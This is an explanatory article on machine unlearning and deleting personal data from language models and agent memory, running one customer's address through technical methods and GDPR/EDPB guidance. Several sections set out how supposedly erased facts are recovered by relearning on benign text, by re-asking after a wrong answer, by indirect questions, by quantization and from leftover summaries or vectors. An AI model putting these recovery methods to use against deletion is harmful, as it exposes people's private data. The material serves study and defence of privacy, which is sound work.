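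Suppose there are 20 shards of ten slices each, and Keller's letter is in the seventh slice of one shard. The operator deletes the letter, loads the copy of that shard's model saved before the seventh slice, and repeats the training for slices seven to ten. If every slice takes the same amount of training, this repeats 4 of the 200 slices, or 2% of the original work. The result is exact because no other shard's model was trained on the letter.

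Sharding avoids less retraining when many people request deletions at once. If 20 requests fall on random shards, they affect about 13 of the 20 models on average (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%). A fact that appears on many web pages is probably in most shards already. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the text, and the system has to run all 20 to answer a question. Hu and colleagues consider both full retraining and such ensembles too computationally demanding for large language models, so most research is on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights.

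### How approximate methods work

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, describe most approximate methods with one objective:

minimize ℓ_f(θ) + λ·ℓ_r(θ)

The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model forgets the data in the forget set, the retain loss ℓ_r rises as it forgets the data in the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. It minimizes the average of ln p_θ(y | x) over the forget set, where x is a prompt such as "Anna Keller lives in" and y is the text to forget, here "Lyon". This objective has no minimum. Reducing the probability of "Lyon" from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers ln p by 2.3, and so does every further tenfold reduction. The derivative of ln p with respect to the logit for "Lyon" is 1 − p, which rises from 0.5 when p = 0.5 to 0.999 when p = 0.001. This gradient is therefore largest after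 the model has stopped answering "Lyon", and the unnecessary updates that follow damage weights that other facts and ordinary grammar depend on.

**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set:

minimize average ln p_θ(forget set) − λ · average ln p_θ(retain set)

The second term limits damage to the model's performance on text that resembles the retain set. The first term still has no minimum, so the balance between the two depends on λ and on stopping training in time.

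**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** changes the forget loss itself. Preference optimization normally trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the rejected answers. If r is the current probability of the answer divided by its probability in the original model, the objective is to

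minimize the average of (2/β) · ln(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that each step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before and 0.002 when it is a thousandth as likely. The push fades as the answer disappears. A smaller β weakens this brake, and as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes, NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

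**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on internal vectors instead of answers. Let h_θ(x) be the vector that a chosen layer produces for a piece of text, and let u be a fixed random vector. RMU minimizes

average ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · average ‖h_θ(x) − h_original(x)‖² over the retain set

The constant c sets the length of the random target, and α sets the weight of the second term. The later layers receive something close to noise when the prompt is about Keller, and nearly the same vectors as before for retained text.

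Three benchmarks supply most of the tests:

- TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers first teach these to a model, so they can also train a reference that never saw the chosen authors.
- MUSE uses Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, and has six criteria, including word-for-word recall, privacy leakage and retained ability.
- WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

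### Bringing a fact back with text that doesn't contain it

Suppose the company unlearns Keller's address and later trains the model on text that doesn't mention it. If the model starts answering "Lyon" again, the weights must still have held information about the address. Researchers call this relearning.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to remove ten TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They then chose one book by each author and trained the unlearned model further on questions and answers that never named that book. When prompted for the famous books of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the original model named *Le Petit Sultan* and the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After further training on text that named only another of his books, the model gave *Le Petit Sultan* again. This training recovered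 the missing title more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, but recovery became harder as unlearning went further.

The same thing happened with copyrighted text. Llama 2 7B recovered the name Hermione Granger after training on Harry Potter excerpts that left her out. In another test, a version of the model memorized passages from one of the novels and then unlearned them. GPT-written general facts about the main characters were enough to bring back some of the original wording.

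To find out why, Hu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. They trained Llama 2 7B on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared one to seven times, then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. After 17 steps of this training, the model produced the pair in every test if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 97% of tests for five times, in 23% for three and in none for one. The last result makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation.

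According to Hu and colleagues, unlearning lowers the probability of each token but leaves the link between tokens in place. For example, once "Anthony" becomes likely again, the model follows it with "Mark". If this also holds for addresses, an address that appeared on dozens of web pages in the training data is more likely to return than one that appeared in a single letter.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form?

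A company that keeps training its model might accidentally bring back facts it had removed, so it matters which kinds of text do this. The BLUR benchmark compares texts of different relevance, and its team concluded that more relevant text recovers more. After unlearning with gradient ascent, Llama 2 7B's answers to Harry Potter questions had a word overlap of 0.29 with the original model's answers. Further training on text about Harry raised this to 0.49, and text about wizards in general raised it to 0.35, while meaningless Latin filler left it at 0.29.

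*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. BLUR made one training pass through each text, so longer texts got more training steps, and recovery can peak partway through. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, text about wizards did almost as well as text about Harry. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler did about as well as either.

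They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test questions. Its similarity to the test questions was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first set, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters would have to change. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning on the questions about the same authors restored none of the missing names, but relearning on the similarly worded questions restored them within a few steps.

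This comparison may understate the effect of topic, because the birthplace questions go from a name to a city while the test goes from a city to a name, and language models often fail to recall a fact in the reverse direction. But the name-pair experiment also suggests form matters. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, whereas Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish did.

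Yoon and colleagues explain the effect by dividing an answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name itself). Unlearning suppresses the template more than the keyword because the template recurs in many answers. Training on other authors' names restores the template, and the model can then produce the forgotten name again.

To fix this, they have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that no single template dominates. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, relearning no longer brought the names back. The method also did less damage, because the model forgot sooner. The model's average score on the authors it should have remembered rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which still leaves a lot of unintended forgetting.

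For Keller's company, the greatest risk may be that a routine update brings back a removed fact. Suppose the company removes "Anna Keller lives in Lyon" and next month trains the model on a thousand new records of the form "Peter Baumann lives in Zurich". None of these records mentions Keller, but they restore the sentence pattern that used to prompt the model to give her city.

### Recovering a fact without retraining

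Relearning requires someone to change the weights, but sometimes a second question is enough to recover a fact. Pan and Wang tested Llama 3 8B on four-option questions from WMDP. The original model answered 66.9% correctly, but after unlearning with NPO it answered only 24.9% correctly, about the same as guessing. When the unlearned model answered wrongly, they told it so and had it choose among the other three options. It was then right 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so it still held much of the information needed to answer.

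The NPO model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 57.4% to 27.7%, again close to guessing. NPO may have mainly broken the model's ability to choose an answer letter, without removing much of the knowledge needed to answer.

RMU initially seemed to work better, because the RMU model kept an MMLU score of 55.2% and its second answers were right only 37% of the time. But when the researchers told it that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer in only 18% of cases, compared with 99% for the NPO model. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than erasure. The RMU model's MMLU accuracy also fell to 23% after a conversation that had touched on the forgotten subject. If the company used RMU on Keller's address, a chat that mentioned her might make the assistant's later answers on other subjects less accurate.

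Indirect questions provide another route. After unlearning, the assistant may be unable to name Keller's city but still place her in France. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of indirect question on models of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. A chain question combines two facts, for example by asking on which continent a person holds citizenship without naming the country. An elimination question rules out alternatives until one is left. The researchers also tried to bring back facts that the models had apparently forgotten, in one case by quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

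| Method | Accuracy lost, direct questions (%) | Accuracy lost, chain questions (%) | Accuracy lost, elimination questions (%) | Forgotten answers recovered by quantization, direct questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 85.7 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 82.3 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 59.2 |

The first three columns give the loss as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 27% would count as 70%. Gradient ascent and NPO hid direct answers fairly well but left most elimination questions answerable. On the 32-billion-weight model, for example, NPO removed 58.9% of the accuracy on direct questions and 15.9% on elimination questions. RMU showed the opposite pattern.

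Some of these correct answers don't require the forgotten fact. A model can guess a continent from a person's name, and it can solve some elimination questions by logic. The study doesn't include a retrained reference, which would show how many correct answers to expect from a model that had never learned the facts.

The quantization result doesn't have this weakness, because rounding the weights adds no information. Unlearning methods tend to change each weight only slightly to protect the model's other abilities. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.508, rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both values into 0.50 and erases the change. An operator who unlearns Keller's address and then compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware could undo the unlearning without noticing.

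This doesn't happen in every test. When Fan and colleagues rounded unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B to 4 bits per weight, gradient difference and NPO were largely unaffected on WMDP. They found rounding more of a problem on MUSE, which tests the removal of particular texts. The difference may also be due to how strongly each team unlearned its models, since a larger weight change is more likely to survive rounding.

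### What multiple-choice tests miss

Fan and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In one example, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose a wrong option, which the usual test counts as successful unlearning, but they produced nonsense when they had to write an answer. A model retrained without the data to be forgotten would have written a fluent answer, even if it was wrong.

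Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage to other abilities. The NPO and RMU models had similar scores on general multiple-choice tests, but the NPO model was much worse at following instructions and at solving mathematics problems in its own words. Multiple-choice tests can underrate methods that train a model to refuse, because the model can still pick the right letter. Some of these methods do much better on tests where the model writes freely.

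BLUR found a related problem when one prompt combines two questions. It joined a question about Harry Potter, which the model was supposed to have forgotten, to one about another fantasy series that it should still know. After gradient ascent, the overlap with the original answer about the other series was 0.31 when that question was asked alone and 0.14 when it followed the Harry Potter question. BLUR doesn't report the original model's overlap on the joined questions, so part of the drop may come from asking two things at once. Still, a customer who asks about Keller and Baumann in one message might get a poor answer about both.

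### Can unlearning be made to last?

Several teams have tried to make relearning harder. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, first showed how fragile plain NPO is. Training a 7-billion-weight model for one pass over as few as 20 to 60 examples from the forget set was enough to undo it. Their defence prepares for such training in advance:

minimize over θ: [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ·ℓ_r(θ)

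Here δ is a possible later change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. The inner maximization finds the change that would undo the most forgetting, and the outer minimization looks for weights at which even this change has little effect. This technique, sharpness-aware minimization, favours flat regions of the loss.

Suppose two models both have a forget loss of 0.1. If their weights shift by δ, the loss rises to 0.1 + 100δ² in the first model and 0.1 + δ² in the second. A shift of 0.1 therefore raises the loss to 1.1 in the first but only to 0.11 in the second, so the second model is much harder to push back towards its old answers with a small amount of training.

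Fan and colleagues report that flatter solutions consistently reduced recovery on WMDP and MUSE, and also helped against prompts designed to get around unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which shares two authors with that paper, compared 12 methods and found that most designs meant to resist recovery did so. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from sharpness-aware minimization were limited and inconsistent.

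Xiao and colleagues attribute relearning to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's internal vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the variation in these vectors lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share. Unlearning mostly shifts the vectors along those directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the shift. By their approximation, the share of a change that relearning reverses after T steps is

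1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If c·σ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction, ten steps reverse 99% of the change. If it is 0.005 for a minor direction, they reverse 5%. The team's method, MCU, therefore removes the dominant directions from the vectors before it computes the forget loss, so that unlearning has to act on the minor ones.

They tested this on the dates of twentieth-century events. After making the model unlearn all the dates, they retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. CIR in the table is an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of the training gradients.

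| Method | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4 | – |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8 | 54.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 33.7 |

With plain RMU, the model recovered nearly everything, including dates absent from the retraining. The combined method prevented almost all of this recovery, and most of the improvement came from CIR. It did less well on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where accuracy rose from 31.7% to 43.3%. On the set of dates, it also reduced general knowledge about as much as RMU alone, with the MMLU score falling from 65.1% to 57.2%.

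Other recent methods perform well until someone retrains the model. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability when used to make a 3-billion-weight model forget 1% of the TOFU authors. NPO scored 0.64. But retraining on the forget set for a single pass noticeably reversed the forgetting, both for BLADE and for PDU, its closest competitor.

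In that test, however, the retraining text contained the forgotten answers, and any model can learn a fact from text that states it. The unlearned model should therefore be compared with a reference model retrained without those facts, to see how quickly each learns them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison for Llama 2 on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained the answers rapidly. The paper's method, DareU, slowed the recovery, but its model still regained the answers faster than the reference did, which is evidence that some of the original information was still in the weights.

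Qian and colleagues' results suggest that removing facts durably also weakens a model's reasoning. A method called PALU removed 93% of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Wikidata facts and resisted most attempts at recovery, but the model kept only half of its score on a set of reasoning tests. RMU preserved 99% of the reasoning score but removed little of the accuracy on the facts. None of the six methods did well on forgetting, resistance to recovery and reasoning at the same time.

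### When hiding a fact is enough

Much of this evidence concerns people who can change the weights. Hu and colleagues' relearning attack requires either a copy of the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. If Keller's company runs the model on its own servers and customers can only send messages, nobody outside the company can retrain it. Hu and colleagues also note that prompt filters could still block a question after relearning. For Keller, an assistant that reliably withholds her address may then be almost as good as one that no longer stores it.

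The weak point of this defence is the word "reliably". A user can tell a model that its answer was wrong, or ask an indirect question, without access to the weights. Qian and colleagues also recovered 49% of the forgotten answers to direct questions from the NPO version of Llama 3.1 8B by sampling its output at random instead of always taking the most probable token. A user can come close to this by asking the same question several times. The company would also have to repeat its tests whenever it compresses the model or trains it on new records, because both change the model.

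Suppression is harder to defend if customers can fine-tune the model. A provider might reject training files that mention Keller, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless-looking records with the same sentence form are much harder to filter. These records could bring her address back, but rejecting them all would make the service useless to many customers. Yoon and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse is far more vulnerable to this kind of data than unlearning.

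If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer control how people prompt or train the model. Robust methods can make recovering a fact slower and more expensive, but only for the attacks that someone has tested. Xiao and colleagues, whose method resisted relearning best on the set of dates, acknowledge that they didn't test it against quantization or prompts designed to get around unlearning.

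## Is deletion complete when a fact is stored separately?

Unlearning is unreliable because a fact in shared weights is mixed with everything else the model has learned. If the company instead keeps Anna Keller's address in a separate record or adapter, it can simply delete that, but the assistant might still get "Lyon" from its weights, from another record, or from a copy of what was deleted.

### Asking again with retrieval on and off

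Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested a model designed for this kind of deletion, a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM) with 382 million weights, trained to look facts up instead of memorizing them. They asked the model each question with the fact in its database, after deleting the fact, and after also switching retrieval off. To delete a fact, they removed its record and every record that stated the same fact under other names.

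For each deleted fact f, they define two values:

L(f) = 1 if the model gives the deleted answer with retrieval off, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if it gives the deleted answer with retrieval on but not with retrieval off, and 0 otherwise

L detects a fact that is still in the weights, and R detects one that the model recovers from the remaining records. Suppose an engineer deletes 1,000 facts and the model still gets 62 of them right: 60 only with retrieval on, one only with retrieval off, and one both ways. L averages 0.2% and R averages 6.0%. With retrieval on, the model gets 61 facts right, or 6.1%. This is the sum of the two averages minus the 0.1% that the model gets right only with retrieval off.

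The full experiment had 12,228 tests, covering 13 databases and six ways of phrasing each question. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of them, or about 14 tests. With retrieval on, the result depended on which other records the database contained:

| Database | Records it contains | Correct before deletion (%) | Recovered after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | Facts from Wikipedia | 46 | 0.7 |
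| Base | Each fact once | 33 | 3.7 |
| Alias | Each fact only under other names | 33 | 6.2 |
| Collision | Also similar facts with different answers | 46 | 7.2 |
| Noise | Also differently worded facts with the same answer | 33 | 13.6 |

In one Noise database, the researchers deleted the record that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. Another record gave Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States", and the model took the answer from that record. In Keller's case, a record of where the company delivers her parcels could supply the deleted fact in the same way.

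The 13.6% is an average of very different results. The model recovered about 35% of deleted facts about countries, 4% of those about sports and none about politicians, but it couldn't answer the questions about politicians before the deletion either. Nearly a quarter of all 12,228 tests used databases with this problem, so they could hardly show a deletion failing. However, the software was set to return the closest record even when none was similar enough to the model's query, and a stricter system might have recovered fewer facts.

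### What may still be in the weights

The 0.11% figure probably understates how much the weights hold, because only exact answers counted. When the model continued sentences about countries with retrieval off, its output in one database contained on average 18% of the words in the correct answers, but none of these outputs counted as a match. Each lookup also returned "unknown" with retrieval off, and an LMLM has learned to continue with whatever a lookup returns. Zhao and colleagues' LMLM of the same size could still complete more than a third of factual statements without its database. The audit therefore shows that the model rarely states a deleted fact in normal use, but it doesn't show that the fact is absent from the weights.

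An ordinary model with RAG may do worse. Its training doesn't keep facts out of the weights, so it may still answer from memory after the company deletes the record. Raeesi and Roed describe this difference but tested only the LMLM. The difference may be small for some facts, since an ordinary model did only slightly better than an LMLM without its database on the biographies Zhao and colleagues used.

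### Copies of the deleted record

Suppose a customer, Keller, tells an assistant that she has moved to Lyon. The assistant extracts this fact from her message, writes a summary of the day, and later uses the summary to update her customer profile. The system also computes a vector for each of these texts so that it can search them, and a backup runs every night. Ding and colleagues describe deletion in such systems as a change to what the search can find, which leaves most of these copies in place.

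In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can still reveal a deleted fact when a summary of the original records remains. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a memory containing an invented secret, built a summary from the records and then deleted the record with the secret. When asked one direct question, the model revealed the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar names and templates. It produced the secret in none of the 400 control cases, where the memory had never contained it.

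Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, found a recovery rate of only about 20% with Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini, in a test with 50 conversation histories. The two results differ mainly because Saleh and colleagues made summaries by joining the original records word for word, whereas Chen and colleagues had a model pick out key personal facts, and it usually left out the secret, a random code. Deleting only the original message did not change what the summaries revealed. Rewriting, redacting or dropping the affected summaries reduced recovery to zero in both studies, but in both the researchers knew exactly which summaries to change.

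A poorly designed test can miss these leaks. In some of Saleh and colleagues' runs, the automatic scoring found no recovered secrets for Mistral-7B, although 77 of 104 replies contained the secret. The scoring program read only one part of each reply, and the model had put the secret in another part.

Copies can also survive in storage that the assistant never searches. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, sent six messages containing three secrets to the memory service Mem0, then used its delete function on every matching memory. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk, partly because Mem0 writes the text of deleted memories to a history table.

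Similarly, many databases mark a vector as deleted and hide it from searches but leave its numbers in the index file. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the locations in 98 Wikipedia biographies from such vectors. Recovery worked just as well from a backup. It depends on the kind of text, though, and they could reconstruct very little from real hospital notes. According to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), cached outputs and skills learned by a neural network may also remain after their source is deleted.

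### Destroying the keys

Finding every copy is difficult, so Ameur and colleagues make the copies unreadable instead. Their system, Linera, encrypts each stored text with a key computed from the keys of the texts it came from:

key of a summary = H(key₁, key₂, …, keyₘ, s)

Here key₁ to keyₘ belong to the texts in the model's prompt when it wrote the summary, s is a secret value for the summary itself, and H is a function that nobody can compute without all its inputs. If the company destroys the key to Keller's message, nobody can compute the keys to the fact, the summary or the profile derived from it. Backup copies also become unreadable, because they stay encrypted under keys that no longer exist.

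They tested this with 71 invented secrets in ten long conversations, where Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories. The researchers then took the role of an attacker who has every file and all the remaining keys. Here is how many secrets they could recover after deletion:

| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Encryption with a separate key for each record | 67 |
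| Linera | 0 |

Separate keys helped so little because the model had copied 60 of the secrets word for word into other memories, each with its own key.

Linera also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the deleted fact. Nobody can tell which parts of the prompt the model used, so Linera treats all of it as a source. If a memory depends on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. For p = 1%, a memory based on four messages has a 4% chance of being lost, and one based on a hundred has a 63% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked through four messages at a time. The model also answered better with the smaller steps before any deletion, with a word-overlap score (F1) of 31.8 compared with 27.8.

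The company can have the model regenerate the lost summaries from the remaining messages. This brought the score for whole-session summaries back up from 13.8 to 27.9. But Linera can't remove the address from a second message in which Keller repeats it, from a copy someone made outside the system, or from the model's weights.

### Records that imply the fact

A fact can also survive in records that never state it. Suppose the company's store contains these three:

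- A: A technician called Marc visited Keller's flat on 4 May.
- B: Marc worked only in Lyon that week.
- C: Marc's expenses for 4 May are all from Lyon.

A and B together reveal Keller's city, and so do A and C. Deleting B isn't enough, because A and C remain, but deleting A breaks both combinations. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, state the general condition. If D is the set of messages that disclose the fact, the deleted set X must satisfy

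D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

where each S is a smallest combination of other records from which someone can infer the fact. In other words, the company must delete every disclosure and at least one record from each combination.

They planted 456 secrets with such evidence in long invented conversations, then tested five memory designs with four language models. Deleting the disclosures and everything derived from them appeared to remove the secrets. In a store that keeps every message, correct answers fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when the researchers gave the same models the surviving evidence directly, the models could still work out 96–99% of the secrets in that store and 85–99% across all designs.

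Next, a language model chose ten more messages to delete from twenty that the search returned. The models could still work out 39–76% of the secrets, although deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough on average. The search often missed the right ones. Evidence that ran through several people or companies was especially hard to find, as B and C would be in a search for Keller's name. Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to leave such a trail, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary customer's address can be inferred. But they show that an assistant's failure to answer is poor evidence that a fact has been deleted, whether from a store or from the weights.

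Linera would not help here either, since nobody derived B or C from Keller's message. The company has to decide how far its duty to delete extends, because B and C may be records it needs for other purposes.

### Detaching an adapter

An adapter made from Keller's letter is another copy of the letter. If the adapter has always been kept separate from the base weights W, those weights never changed, and detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly. The operator must then delete the adapter file and its backups, and also the letter, because the hypernetwork could use it to produce the same adapter again in under a second.

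Merging the adapter makes deletion less exact. Subtracting BA from W + BA gives W in ordinary arithmetic, but computers round the stored weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 1 + 0.003 is stored as 1, and subtracting 0.003 again gives about 0.996. The result therefore differs slightly from the original matrix. An operator who merges adapters should keep a copy of W and rebuild the model from it.

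Detaching the adapter also can't undo later training on its output. Suppose the assistant tells a courier that Keller lives in Lyon, and the company later fine-tunes its model on a log of that conversation. Removing the first adapter then leaves the address in W or in another adapter.

Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, describe SoLA, an editor that stores each edit in its own adapter and uses a routing mechanism to decide which adapters to activate. The operator removes an edit by disabling its adapter. *FlexOlmo* (2025) keeps data in removable modules on a larger scale. Larger modules make it harder to delete one person's data. If one module was trained on a thousand customers' files, the company has to drop all of them or retrain the module without Keller's, as with sharded training.

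### Reverting an edit

ROME and MEMIT change the weights themselves, so there is nothing to detach. Caddeo and colleagues tried to reverse such edits with a second edit. If the first edit changed Basel to Lyon, the second changed it back. They tested this on false facts from CounterFact, starting with a fresh model each time. The table shows results for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The last two columns give the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer was more probable than the false one.

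| Method | Old answer preferred after reverting (%) | Similar subjects correct after the edit (%) | Similar subjects correct after reverting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100 | 10.2 | 99.3 |

Reverting nearly always brought the old answer back. The last column is harder to interpret, because a higher number isn't necessarily better. Meng and colleagues measured 83.0% for the unedited GPT-J, so ROME and MEMIT came close to the original. Fine-tuning ended 16 points above it, probably because the similar subjects share the old answer and the second round of training made the model give that answer for all of them. In Keller's case, the assistant would also start to place people in Basel when it couldn't name their city before.

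In 4 of 1,000 cases, ROME made the model collapse, and reversing the edit didn't repair it. The same four facts caused this in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and all were about the locations or twin cities of places. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was over a million times its original value after the reversal. MEMIT caused no collapses. Caddeo and colleagues used it to make and reverse several edits together, but they always reversed the edits immediately, so it is unclear how well reversal works after later edits.

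Reverting can correct a mistaken edit, but it doesn't meet Keller's request, because it makes the assistant answer "Basel" again and she wants it to give neither city. The test checks only that "Basel" is more probable than "Lyon", so "Lyon" could remain a close second. Restoring a saved copy of the old matrix removes the edit completely, but it also undoes every later edit to that matrix and leaves whatever the model stored about Keller before the edit.

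## What does the law require of a provider asked to erase a fact?

European law treats Anna Keller's two requests separately. She used the right to rectification in Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, when she asked the company to replace Basel with Lyon, and the right to erasure in Article 17 when she asked it to delete the address. The GDPR applies wherever the company has its office, because the company serves a customer in France. The company normally has one month to respond.

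Keller can have her data erased only on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs it, if she withdraws the consent the company relied on, or if the company used it unlawfully. If she is waiting for a parcel, the company can keep her address until the parcel arrives. There are also exceptions, including for legal duties and legal claims. Tax law, for example, may require the company to keep an invoice for years.

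The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces nearly the same rights in the UK. Its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* (December 2024) explains that a company with overriding interests can refuse a request to erase data, but those interests don't allow it to refuse to correct data that the person can show is wrong.

Both rights concern personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A record that places Keller in Lyon clearly qualifies. For a model, the first question is whether the weights contain personal data. If they don't, they hold nothing that Keller can ask the company to erase.

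### Do the weights contain personal data?

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model can fall within the definition.

Some models contain personal data by design. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice and one designed to give out personal data from its training when asked about a particular person. If the company trains an adapter on Keller's letter so that the assistant can give her address, its system seems to be one of these. The same should apply to an edit that writes "Lyon" into the weights.

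A general model that happened to learn about Keller from the web needs closer examination. According to the EDPB, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original text but still lets someone recover it. The model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts personal data directly from the model;
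- that someone obtains it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

A regulator has to consider every means that the company or anyone else, including people who might obtain the model without permission, is reasonably likely to use. It may expect tougher tests of a published model than of one that only employees can use. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Its examples of attacks include membership inference and attempts to make a model repeat its training text. It doesn't list relearning or quantization, but a company that publishes an unlearned model should probably test both, since they have brought back facts that seemed erased.

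The company has to document all this. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, the regulator can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to delete some or all of the training data, or the model itself. The regulator has to weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The difficulty of retraining may therefore affect what a regulator orders, but not whether the weights contain Keller's address.

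The EDPB also lists voluntary safeguards. A developer could let people report that a model has memorized their data, with steps to reproduce the problem, and then try to make the model unlearn the data. A company that deploys a model could try to remove or suppress personal data. Such measures can strengthen the argument for using the data without consent. The EDPB doesn't state that suppression satisfies a request under Article 17.

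### A model with and without Keller's data

The EDPB adopted two relevant sets of draft guidelines on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Hunton, both were open for public comment until 30 October, and the final versions may differ from the drafts.

The first, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), deals with data of all kinds, including AI models. It offers a way to decide whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data. Ideally, an investigator traces how the system arrived at the inference. If the system is too opaque, the investigator can compare two versions:

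A(D), produced from the full dataset D

A(D′), produced from D′, a copy of D without any data about the person

Suppose a model trained on D gives "Lyon" a probability of 60% after "Anna Keller lives in", and a model trained on D′ gives it 4%. The first model's answer depends on Keller's data, so its weights contain information about her. If both models give 4%, that probability comes from general information about people.

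This resembles the comparison with a retrained reference but can be stricter. A reference trained without Keller's letter may still have learned from the web page about her choir, whereas D′ leaves out that page too. An unlearned model could therefore match its retrained reference perfectly and still contain personal data by the EDPB's standard.

When neither tracing nor training a second model is possible, the EDPB allows a company to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. The company could gather such evidence by comparing the model's answers about Keller with its answers about invented customers.

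A data extraction technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but whoever uses it needs some reason to trust the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attempt to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organization doesn't count because it gets only one right, with no way to tell which. By analogy, a model that names a city for every customer and happens to be right about Keller hasn't necessarily disclosed her address.

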